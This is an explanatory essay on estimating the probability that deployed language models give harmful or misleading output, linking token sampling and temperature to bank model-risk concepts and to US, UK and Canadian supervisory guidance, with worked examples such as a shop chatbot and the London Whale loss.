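# Model risk in deployed language models: defining and estimating the probability of harmful or misleading output

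## Background: random outputs, risk and deployment

Model risk is a banking term for the losses and other bad consequences that follow when people rely on a wrong model or misuse a sound one. For decades, these models were mostly formulas for pricing securities or scoring borrowers. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the term has gained a second, narrower meaning, which is the chance that a model in use produces a harmful or misleading output. That chance is hard to estimate because a model can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, and the failures that matter most may occur once in a million responses or less. Both difficulties start with how a language model produces text.

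### How one prompt yields many responses

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end. The starting text is called the prompt, and the text added by the loop is the response.

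The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁ to yₙ:

P(response | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A token corresponds very roughly to three-quarters of an English word, so an answer of 300 words takes about 400 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences of that length. Nearly all of them are gibberish with a negligible probability, but the sensible ones are still far too many for anyone to list and check. The product also shows how small chances accumulate. If each token had a 99.9% chance of keeping the answer on a correct track, all 400 would do so only 67% of the time. (Real models sometimes recover from a bad start, and the chances at successive tokens are not independent, so take this as an illustration of compounding and not as an estimate.)

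How much the responses vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. Take an invented shop that accepts returns within 30 days and runs a chatbot for its customers. A customer asks how long she has to send back a pair of shoes, and the response so far reads "You have". The model computes a raw score z for each candidate token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

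At a temperature T of 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Changing T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, for example, this means squaring each probability before rescaling. Suppose at T = 1 the token "30" has a probability of 90% and three wrong numbers share the rest.

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | Greedy decoding |
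|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (correct) | 99.4% | 90% | 64.7% | 100% |
| 60 | 0.4% | 6% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 14 | 0.1% | 3% | 11.8% | 0% |
| 90 | 0.01% | 1% | 6.8% | 0% |

Every column uses the same model, but its chance of misinforming this customer ranges from zero to more than a third, depending on a number that the shop's engineers set.

Greedy decoding, in the last column, means taking the most probable token at every step. The formula approaches it as T falls towards zero, and many interfaces offer it as "temperature zero". It removes nearly all the randomness for a fixed prompt, though hosted services can still return different texts because rounding can depend on which other requests the server processes at the same time. Lowering the temperature reduces errors where the most probable token is right, but increases them where it is wrong. For example, suppose the chatbot's prompt contains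 an old help page from when the shop allowed 60 days, and that page moves the probabilities to 55% for "60" and 45% for "30". Sampling at T = 1 then gives the wrong answer in 55% of responses, sampling at T = 0.5 in about 60%, and greedy decoding every time.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, but this does not always produce the most probable response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, while B has one continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a response whose probability is 0.06, although the response through B has probability 0.36. A tester who checks only the greedy response may therefore see one that users of a sampled model rarely see.

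The exponential in the formula is never zero, so under plain sampling every token has some chance of being drawn and no response is strictly impossible. Chatterji and colleagues describe two stages of training. The model first learns to predict the next word over an enormous body of text, and then learns to produce responses that count as good, usually with safety constraints against certain classes of response. The second stage makes bad responses rarer. Some operators also discard the least likely tokens before each draw, which does rule out some responses. For the rest, the question is usually how often a model produces a given kind of response. In practice, there is a very large difference between a response so rare that it will never happen and one that happens once in a million times.

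### What deployment adds

Deployment means putting the model inside a product and opening it to users. The product has parts that the bare model lacks, including a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that the company sends to the model with every query. The product usually sends earlier messages in the conversation too, and it may send documents that the software has looked up. The customer who asks about her shoes types one line, but the model can receive a prompt that is pages long. Because the rest of the prompt can differ, two customers who type the same line can face different probabilities of a wrong answer.

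Many companies add filters, separate programs that check prompts or responses and block some of them. If a model gives dangerous instructions in one of 1,000 responses to some kind of prompt, and a filter blocks 90% of those, dangerous instructions reach users in one of 10,000 responses. But a filter built to detect recipes for explosives won't block a response that gives a wrong refund date.

Tools can bring text into the prompt that neither the user nor the company wrote. Chatterji and colleagues mention two such tools, web search and external databases, among the features OpenAI has added to ChatGPT. Newer tools also let the model act. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* presents ChatGPT Work as a move from answering questions to completing complex, multistep work. When the output is an action, such as paying out a refund, a mistake takes effect without anyone reading the output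 first. One request can also set off a long series of model calls, each with its own chance of going wrong. OpenAI reports that agentic work through its coding product Codex now makes up 99.8% of weekly output tokens within the company.

The model itself also changes. Between its launch in November 2022 and September 2025, ChatGPT ran on a succession of models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Chatterji and colleagues also note occasional updates to the weights (the numbers set in training) and the system prompt. An estimate of how often the product fails describes one version and has to be rechecked after an update, which users may not know about.

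Users change too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users. Six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many distinct tasks. So a set of test prompts that resembled real use when someone wrote it can stop resembling it even if the model stays the same. Outsiders can only partly track these changes, because the figures in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leave out enterprise accounts and Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that the figures therefore probably underrepresent business and technical uses.

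In August 2025, OpenAI said users were sending ChatGPT more than three billion messages a day, according to Samaa TV's *ChatGPT hits 700m weekly users over 4x from last year*. That total includes business and education accounts. For consumer accounts alone, Chatterji and colleagues counted 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. The daily total is probably higher now, since The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* gives OpenAI's figure for late September 2026 as 1.2 billion weekly users, up from about 700 million when the company announced the three billion. All of these numbers come from OpenAI or its staff.

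At three billion responses a day, a failure with a probability of one in a million happens about 3,000 times a day, and one with a probability of one in a billion happens about three times. A developer who tries 10,000 prompts before release will most likely see neither. Similarly, the 1.9% of messages that Chatterji and colleagues classify as relationships and personal reflection, a share they call fairly small, amounts to about 50 million messages a day at the June 2025 volume.

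### Risk, hazard, failure and harm

Risk usually means both how often something goes wrong and how bad the consequences are. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology similarly combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences, but includes good consequences as well as bad ones.

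Neither text specifies how to combine the two parts. They are commonly multiplied to give an expected loss. By that measure, a 1% chance of losing $100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million are both $1, though a regulator or an insurer may well view them differently.

The two definitions also attach the probability to different things. In the AI Act it is the probability of harm, whereas the American framework starts from an event, which could be the bad output itself. For a chatbot the difference is large, because most wrong answers hurt nobody. Three words keep the steps apart:

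- A hazard is a condition that makes a bad output more likely. In the shop, it is the old help page that still sits in the database the chatbot searches.
- A failure is a response that meets a stated definition of harmful or misleading. Here it is the message telling a customer that she has 60 days.
- Harm is what happens to someone as a result. The customer waits until day 45, the shop refuses the return, and she is out $120.

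Any of these can occur without the next. Say the chatbot answers 10,000 refund questions a month with greedy decoding, and the search step returns the old page for 4% of them. The chatbot always answers correctly from the current page and incorrectly from the old one, so it fails 400 times. Most of those customers send their shoes back within 30 days anyway, or never wanted to return them, and only one in ten misses the real deadline because of what the chatbot said. Those 40 customers are harmed, losing $4,800 in total. The probability of failure is therefore 4% per question, and the probability of harm is 0.4%. Greedy decoding adds no randomness, but chance still enters through the questions customers ask and the pages the search returns, so a company that sets the temperature to zero still has to estimate a probability.

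The shop can step in at each point. It can delete the old page, which removes the hazard. It can have a program compare every stated deadline with the current rule and block any answer that gets it wrong before a customer reads it. It can also honour whatever the chatbot promised, so that the shop bears the loss instead of the customers.

Severity depends on what people use the answer for. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, places customer service chatbots among the applications that present no particular risks and face few or no rules. That seems a fair judgement of severity when the question is about a pair of shoes, but it doesn't indicate how often such chatbots are wrong. Wrong answers to health questions can be more serious. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* cites an OpenAI figure that 300 million people a week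 bring health questions to ChatGPT. CBS News also reports a lawsuit in which a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice nearly led to his death after a pulmonary embolism. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care. The allegation is unproven, but it shows how much two wrong answers can differ in the harm they cause, even if a model gives them equally often.

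### The two senses of model risk

The shop's figures also show the difference between the two meanings of "model risk". In the narrow sense, the chatbot's model risk is the 4% probability that a response misleads. The probability for one prompt, the average over all prompts and the probability of at least one failure in a whole deployment are different numbers, so it matters which one is meant. In the banking sense, model risk is what the shop stands to lose by relying on the chatbot. If the shop honours the wrong deadlines, that is $4,800 a month, plus whatever it loses from complaints and customers leaving.

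The loss depends on the probability of a wrong answer, how many people ask, how many of them act on a wrong answer, and what each mistake costs. A shop with the same 4% failure rate and a hundred times the customers has the same model risk in the narrow sense, but about a hundred times the loss. Loss can also arise when the output is correct. For example, if a manager uses the chatbot's correct answers about consumer returns to settle a wholesale contract with different terms, the shop still loses money. A low failure rate therefore does not guarantee a small loss, but working out the loss still requires an estimate of the failure rate, which is the hardest of these factors to obtain for language models.

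## Model risk as banks define it, and whether it covers language models

The invented shop can lose money if its chatbot gives a wrong answer or if a manager misuses a right one. Banks have counted both kinds of failure as model risk since the 1990s, when traders came to depend on formulas to value derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share. An early account is *Model Risk* (1996) by Emanuel Derman, who worked on such formulas at Goldman Sachs. *Model Risk and Its Control* (2000), published in Monetary and Economic Studies, lists six types of model risk from Derman's paper. This table gives an invented example of each for a bank that values options, which give their holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price.

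| Derman's type | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Inapplicability of modelling | The share price depends on a court ruling next week, which no formula can predict |
| Incorrect model | The formula assumes that share prices never jump, and they do |
| Correct model, incorrect solution | An analyst makes a slip in the algebra |
| Correct model, inappropriate use | The formula gives the right price for one option, and the bank assumes it could sell a million at that price |
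| Badly approximated solution | The computer simulates 100 possible price paths where it needs 100,000 |
| Software and hardware bug | The program reads an interest rate of 5% as 0.5% |

Of the six, only the inappropriate use of a correct model involves no error in the calculation itself. Banks kept using models despite all six. Many traders went on using Black–Scholes, the best-known formula for pricing options, knowing its limitations well, and *Model Risk and Its Control* argues that they no longer had the choice to stop. A bank that sells options has to quote a price for them, and a flawed formula is usually better than a guess.

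American supervisors took up the subject at about the same time. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on checking models in 2000. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published the broader *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers usually call SR 11-7 after the number of its covering letter. It defines model risk as the possibility of "adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs and reports".

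The 2011 guidance gives two main reasons why this risk arises. The first is that the model is wrong, either because of a mistake made anywhere from design to code or because of bad input data, such as the old help page in the shop's database. The second is that people misuse a model that works as intended. A bank may do this on purpose, for instance by applying a model for one product to a new one, or without noticing, because its customers or markets have changed and the model has not. Later classifications mostly rearrange these two reasons. *Model Risk Governance*, a set of course slides (Osterrieder, 2025), divides the first into design risk and implementation risk and keeps misuse as a third category.

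### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's loss of about $6 billion in 2012 involved both a wrong model and bad use of one. The loss came from credit derivatives, which pay out depending on whether companies default on their debts. The bank's chief investment office, whose main job was to balance assets against liabilities, had built up a position in them so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind it the London Whale.

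The office tracked its risk with value at risk, or VaR. A one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level means that the portfolio should lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the office went over its VaR limit. At the end of that month the bank switched to a new VaR model, with the approval of a risk committee, and the reported VaR fell below the limit.

A year later, the task force that the bank had set up to examine the losses reported a mistake in the spreadsheets behind the new model. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) summarises the finding as an error in a formula that lowered the VaR. The model needed to know how much certain market measures of default risk moved from one day to the next. Its author meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum:

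intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out at half its proper size. If a measure rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet recorded a rise of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. For a simple portfolio whose VaR is proportional to the size of these changes, a true VaR of $100 million would appear as $50 million. The real portfolio was more complicated, and the task force could not establish how much the error had lowered the actual figure.

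The misuse was relying too heavily on VaR when making decisions. VaR describes losses on fairly ordinary days, when a bank can buy and sell at market prices. It gives little idea of what a bank could lose when it holds so much of an asset that its own selling drives the price down, as the office did. Even a correct VaR would therefore have been a poor reason to feel safe. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides on the bank's investigation published that July, describes the office's judgement, execution and escalation in early 2012 as poor and concludes that scrutiny had not kept pace with what the office was doing.

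A US Senate subcommittee was harsher, finding that the office had disregarded several internal indicators of rising risk, manipulated models and hidden hundreds of millions of dollars of losses, according to Investment Executive's *JPMorgan misled investors, regulators*. If that is right, some people in the office wanted a low VaR, and a correct formula might not have stopped the trades. JPMorgan had a reason to prefer explaining the loss to shareholders as an honest spreadsheet mistake rather than manipulation, although its own report put only part of the blame on the spreadsheet. The error and the misuse also made each other worse, since a VaR that was too low mattered mainly because managers used it to decide how much risk the office could take.

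### The 2026 definition

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences associated with models", which may result from decisions based on the models' output. It repeats, almost word for word, the 2011 warning that an accurate model can carry high risk when people misapply it, but much else is different.

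| | Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011 | Federal Reserve, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model is | a quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | a complex quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates, excluding simple arithmetic and rule-based software |
| The consequences are | adverse | adverse and financial |
| Examples of consequences | financial loss, poor business decisions, damage to reputation | financial loss, errors in financial statements, flawed financial and risk decisions |
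| Intended for | all banks the two agencies supervise, in proportion to their use of models | mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| A bank that does not follow it | may fall short of supervisory expectations | will face no supervisory criticism for that alone |

The exclusion of simple arithmetic calculations "such as those found within spreadsheets" probably doesn't cover the London Whale's model, because a VaR calculation applies statistical theory whatever software it runs on. But the mistake in that model was one of simple arithmetic, a division by the wrong number. Whether a calculation counts as a model is a poor guide to how much damage an error in it can do.

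Adding the word "financial" matters more for chatbots. If the shop honours the wrong deadlines, it loses $4,800 a month. If it refuses the returns, its customers bear that loss. The failure rate and the total harm are the same either way, but a definition that counts only the financial consequences for the business gives very different risks. Such a definition also leaves out the harm when a bank's chatbot misleads people about a fee, unless those people complain, sue or leave.

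Some of that harm used to count indirectly, as damage to the bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve had already dropped reputation as a component of its bank examinations in June 2025, according to a notice on the current copy of its covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). A company that adopts the 2026 definition for its chatbot would need some other way to count harm to users.

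### Inherent risk, exposure, purpose and materiality

Under SR 26-2, the overall size of a model risk depends on the model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model itself, including its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and any limits in the data. Exposure and purpose together determine materiality. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the portfolio concerned. Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for, and a model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally ranks above one that does neither. The guidance gives no formula for combining inherent risk and materiality.

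Suppose a bank tries out a credit-scoring model on $20 million of store-card loans and later uses it for $20 billion of mortgages of a similar kind. The inherent risk may hardly change, but materiality rises because the exposure is a thousand times greater. If the bank then also uses the scores to calculate how much capital the law requires it to hold, materiality rises again because the purpose is more important, even though the portfolio is no larger.

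A bank may decide that a model is immaterial, in which case it needs to do little more than keep the model on a list and monitor its performance and any conditions that would make it material. Those conditions are easy to neglect with a language model. For example, an assistant that drafts internal notes may start out immaterial, but then staff discover that it writes good letters and begin sending its drafts to customers with few changes. This new use could make the model material even though the model itself hasn't changed, and the team that judged it immaterial may not have been told.

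None of these parts is a probability, but the chance that a response misleads someone belongs mainly under inherent risk. The word "inherent" fits language models only loosely, because much of that chance depends on how a company sets the model up. Two banks can buy the same model and have chatbots that fail at different rates. SR 26-2 notes that a similar model at two banks may present different risks.

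Both versions of the guidance also ask about aggregate risk, which arises because models depend on each other or share data, assumptions or methods. Take a bank with ten models, each with a 2% chance of a serious error in a given year. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one model goes wrong is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

and the chance that all ten go wrong in the same year is about one in 10¹⁷. Now suppose instead that the only source of error is a data feed that all ten models share, and that it has a 2% chance of being faulty. Then the chance of any trouble in a year falls to 2%, but when trouble comes, all ten models fail together. The average number of failures is 0.2 a year either way. A bank that could absorb one or two failures but not ten is far safer in the independent case, and it wouldn't learn this by examining each model separately.

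Language models often raise this problem because one model can do many jobs. A bank might run its customer chatbot, complaint summaries and drafting assistant on one supplier's model. If an update makes that model worse at reading fee tables, all three products get worse at the same time.

### Model risk and operational risk

Operational risk is an older and wider category. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, defines it as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events. It includes fraud, fires, power cuts and clerical errors. As a rough test, a loss belongs to model risk if it happened because somebody relied on a model's output. A day-long chatbot outage is an operational problem, but if the chatbot tells customers that a transfer is free when it costs $30, and the bank has to refund them, the loss came from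 reliance on a wrong output.

Model risk and operational risk overlap when a model is wrong because of an ordinary mistake. Derman's list of model risks includes software and hardware bugs, so he would count the London Whale's spreadsheet error as model risk. JPMorgan's task force called it an operational error. Both labels are reasonable, because a failed process produced the wrong number and people then relied on it. Writing about derivatives trading, Derman thought that people worried about model risk when "the largest risks are procedural, administrative and operational".

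Software that acts by itself makes the distinction even less clear. Suppose an agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, sends a refund to the wrong account. The error looks like a failed process because nobody read the model's output and relied on it, but the bank did rely on the model when it let the agent make payments. The classification matters because it decides who checks the system. Specialists in model risk would probably ask how often the agent picks the wrong account, and operations staff would ask how quickly the bank can stop it and recover the money. The bank needs both answers however it classifies the risk.

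### Is a language model a "model"?

Under American bank supervisors' definition, a model must produce quantitative estimates. Most people use language models to produce text, so the definition may not cover them.

The 2011 guidance allows the inputs to be qualitative, such as an expert's opinion, "provided that the output is quantitative in nature". A language model's next-token probabilities are quantitative estimates, so it arguably meets this condition. But a customer asking about her overdraft sees only a sentence, which isn't an estimate of anything. The bank wants to know whether the sentence gives the correct cost of the overdraft, and the token probabilities don't measure that.

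Whether the 2011 guidance covers a language model therefore seems to depend on the task. If a bank uses one to read a loan application and return a probability of default, the output is the kind of number the guidance was about, but if the bank uses the same model to explain the decision to the applicant, the output is prose. Under a footnote in the guidance, banks should also apply a rigorous control process to more qualitative approaches, even though these fall outside its scope.

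SR 26-2 keeps the requirement of quantitative estimates, but its third footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The principles still apply to other AI. Since novelty is the stated reason, the exclusion doesn't depend on whether the output is a number. The guidance covers a neural network that scores card payments for signs of fraud but, on a plain reading, not a language model that produces the same kind of score, even though the bank would use either score to decide which payments to block.

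The footnote also tells banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to guide the controls on any tools the guidance excludes. Banks are therefore still expected to have controls on language models, but each bank has to work out what those controls should be.

Other countries define models differently. Canada's Guideline E-23, from the federal supervisor of financial institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers models that turn input data into results. Its definition explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods, and the results don't have to be numbers. Osterrieder notes that the British equivalent is SS1/23, which took effect in 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued it for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition closely follows the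 American one of 2011, but allows qualitative as well as quantitative output.

| | What a model has to produce | Does a chatbot that answers questions about fees fit? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2011 | Quantitative estimates | Doubtful |
| United States, 2026 | Quantitative estimates | No, generative AI is excluded |
| United Kingdom, SS1/23 | Quantitative or qualitative output | Yes, on the wording |
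| Canada, E-23 | Results | Yes, on the wording |

A bank that runs the same chatbot in Toronto, London and New York could therefore have to treat it as a model in Toronto and London but not in New York, although the classification does not affect the chance that the chatbot misstates a fee.

### The American framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, "Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework", which addresses the systems that SR 26-2 had left out. The OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The change of name follows an executive order published on 2 October 2026.

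The framework is a resource for examiners, the officials who inspect banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards, and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners should look at how AI adds to the risks that banks already manage, including operational, compliance and credit risk, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk.

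The November framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure or misuse grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. SR 26-2, the April guidance, instead excludes both rule-based software and generative AI from its definition of a model because of how they work. The November framework gives more weight to what they can do to the bank and its customers, which is close to the older guidance's idea of materiality.

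The framework has 16 components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars:

- Purpose is about which actions the system may take.
- Risk is about the consequences if an output or action is not fit for purpose.
- Control includes human review, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance and cybersecurity.
- Oversight settles who monitors the system and who is accountable for it.
- Resilience is the bank's ability to detect and contain a failure, recover from it, and keep critical services going.
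- Assurance is the evidence that the controls keep working, such as tests, documentation and internal audits.

Two of the components, human review and cybersecurity, appear in two pillars each.

The framework also sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. The factors include how serious and how reversible a decision is, how much the system does without a person, how sensitive its data are, and whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples include real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, the critical tier, and AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an AI agent sends to customers on its own initiative in Tier 2. Tier 4 is for uses that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework*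 (2026).

The tiers rate customer service as riskier than the German regulator's guide does, which lists customer service chatbots among applications with no particular risks. The two are not strictly comparable, since a chatbot that answers a question is different from an agent that starts the conversation. Still, if a bank's chatbot gives someone a wrong figure for what they owe, they may miss a payment. The tiers also leave much to judgement. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the framework has no mandatory scoring formula and assigns no fixed set of controls to any tier.

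SR 26-2 excluded language models from its model risk management guidance, but the OCC's framework includes model risk management among its 16 components. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some model risk management principles may be instructive for AI, but that banks may adapt how often and how widely they check a system, and how independent the checkers are. Reasons to adapt include outputs that vary between runs and models that a supplier keeps updating. The firm also notes that monitoring may address both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

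The framework also warns about AI that tells customers something materially inaccurate, misleading or inconsistent with a product's terms, including made-up statements about fees, rates, account status and policies. Ballard Spahr's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Banks’ Use Of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) adds that a system may work normally in a technical sense while it takes harmful actions. When the shop's chatbot quotes the old deadline, for example, every server is running and no program reports an error, so a company that only monitors for crashes will not notice the wrong answer.

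### The dispute over the exclusion

The better argument for leaving language models out of SR 26-2 is that the old methods of checking models fit them badly. A specialist who checks a credit-scoring formula can run it on last year's loans and expect the same results tomorrow. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, and its supplier may change the model after the check but before the bank starts using it. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that, under the OCC's own framework, a check at a single point in time may be insufficient for such systems. If banks had to follow the usual procedure anyway, they might produce a lot of paperwork that gave them false confidence.

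A critic could accept all of this and still argue that supervisors can keep language models in scope by changing the methods of checking that fit them badly. The Federal Reserve's covering letter to the 2011 guidance already acknowledged that banks sometimes cannot use the main validation tools, for example because they lack data, and asked them to pay even more attention to the model's limitations in those cases. Canada and Britain have also kept their definitions broad enough to include language models, which suggests that the principles can extend to them, though it is too early to tell how well they work there.

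Supporters of the exclusion also argue that the old rules slowed banks down. The argument has some merit, because a bank that had to put every drafting assistant through the same checks as the model that sets its capital would deploy few of them. The OCC (2026) linked the April revision to a wider effort to reduce unnecessary burden, but that was a reason for revising the guidance as a whole and doesn't show that SR 11-7 held back AI in particular. Under the 2011 text, banks were also supposed to match their effort to materiality, so a bank that put a drafting assistant through the full procedure was arguably misreading it. It is hard to know how much of the delay came from the guidance rather than from banks' other worries, such as privacy. Even a measured delay would not settle whether the exclusion is justified, because some of the delayed systems may have needed the extra checks.

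The case against the exclusion starts with SR 26-2's own criteria, under which inherent risk rises with a model's complexity and the number of assumptions it needs. Large language models are among the most complex models a bank can use, and because they are new, people have less experience of how they fail. It is strange for guidance on model risk to leave out the models that score worst on its criteria. The natural reply is that the criteria show where a bank needs to be careful, but don't show that the guidance's methods are the right ones for these models.

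American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, also raises a practical objection, that the agencies have left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI by themselves, especially about agents. It cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, in which US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978%, or nearly elevenfold, between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. The growth in lawsuits is weak evidence about model risk in banks. ChatGPT only came out in November 2022, so the starting number must have been small. The figure also covers all lawsuits related to generative AI, including copyright disputes over training data, which have little to do with what a bank's chatbot tells its customers. The gaps in insurance could still matter to a bank that has to pay for a chatbot's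 mistakes.

The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) also warns that classification errors can build up over time and create blind spots. It recalls how investors and regulators once treated all AAA-rated debt as equally safe, whether it came from a solid company or a complicated bundle of mortgages. "Generative AI" could become a similar label, since it covers both an assistant that tidies up meeting notes and an agent that moves money. But this argument also counts against simply putting all language models back under the guidance, and supports sorting them by use, as the OCC's tiers try to do.

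The OCC's framework addresses many of the missing topics, so the most common complaint, that nothing replaced the old rules, is less accurate now than it was in April. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to release a framework specifically for AI. However, the OCC supervises only some American banks, and it wrote the framework for examiners. Mayer Brown also observes that the language is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. A bank can use the framework to learn which questions an examiner is likely to ask, but not what it is required to do.

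The exclusion also changes less than it first appears to, because SR 26-2 is not binding even for the models it covers. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. They can do so whether or not a language model counts as a "model", since a bank has the same legal duties to its customers when a chatbot misstates a fee as when an employee does. The bigger change in April 2026 may therefore have been that the guidance lost force for all models, not that its scope narrowed. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, advises banks to build their programmes around the risk rather than the footnote. That seems sensible, especially for a bank with operations in Canada or Britain, which may have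 to treat its chatbot as a model there anyway.

The American position may change again. The three agencies promised when they issued the April guidance that they would publish a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). In mid-May the law firm Orrick (2026) still described the request as a plan, and noted that the responses may inform what supervisors later expect of banks.

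## What counts as a harmful or misleading output

To estimate how often its chatbot fails, the shop first needs a rule for which responses are failures. For return deadlines this is easy, because a response fails if the number of days differs from the current policy. But suppose a customer asks whether a pair of running shoes would suit her bad knee. The response might fail if any statement in it is wrong, if it leaves out something she needs to know, or only if following it would probably hurt her. Each rule picks out a different set F of failing responses, and the per-prompt failure probability is the total probability of the responses in that set:

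P(failure | x) = Σ P(r | x), summed over all responses r in F

The model and its settings determine the probabilities P(r | x), but people choose F. The same chatbot can therefore have a failure probability of 1% under one definition of F and 50% under another, and both figures can be correct.

### False, misleading and harmful output

A response is false if it states something that was not true when the model produced the response. It is misleading if it would leave a reasonable reader with a false belief that matters to them, even if every statement in it is true. It is harmful if it is likely to leave the reader or someone else worse off. Calling a response harmful is therefore a prediction, which may turn out wrong if nobody acts on the response.

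These properties often occur together, but not always. If the chatbot tells a customer that the shop opened in 1987 when it opened in 1989, the response is false but almost certainly harmless.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, includes an example of misleading by omission. Asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT answered that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. The source had 219 disasters on record, but its researchers had enough information to investigate only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Strictly speaking, the word "analysed" makes ChatGPT's sentence false. Saying that researchers found an effect in 25 of 219 recorded disasters would have been true but just as misleading, because it omits that only 29 were investigated.

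A response can also be accurate but harmful to a particular reader. Suppose a man with psychosis writes that his neighbours are sending him messages through the television, and the model replies that they are not. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) count this reply as a failure in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*. They developed their criteria with psychologists and psychiatrists, and they reason that challenging a delusion is unlikely to help and may make the person look for more evidence to support it.

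*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, by Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues of Wells Fargo (2025), makes a similar distinction. It lists factually incorrect content separately from toxicity, which can be factually correct but offensive or biased. Comparing a response with the bank's documents can reveal a wrong fee, but it won't show whether the response is insulting.

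### Hallucination and sycophancy

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. This definition excludes gibberish, which current models rarely produce and which would not mislead anyone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

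Some researchers instead use "hallucination" for a statement without support in the prompt or the training data. If the chatbot reads the shop's old help page and tells a customer she has 60 days, the statement is false but has support in the prompt, so it is a hallucination only under the earlier definition. A company that checks only whether responses match the retrieved documents would not count it as a failure.

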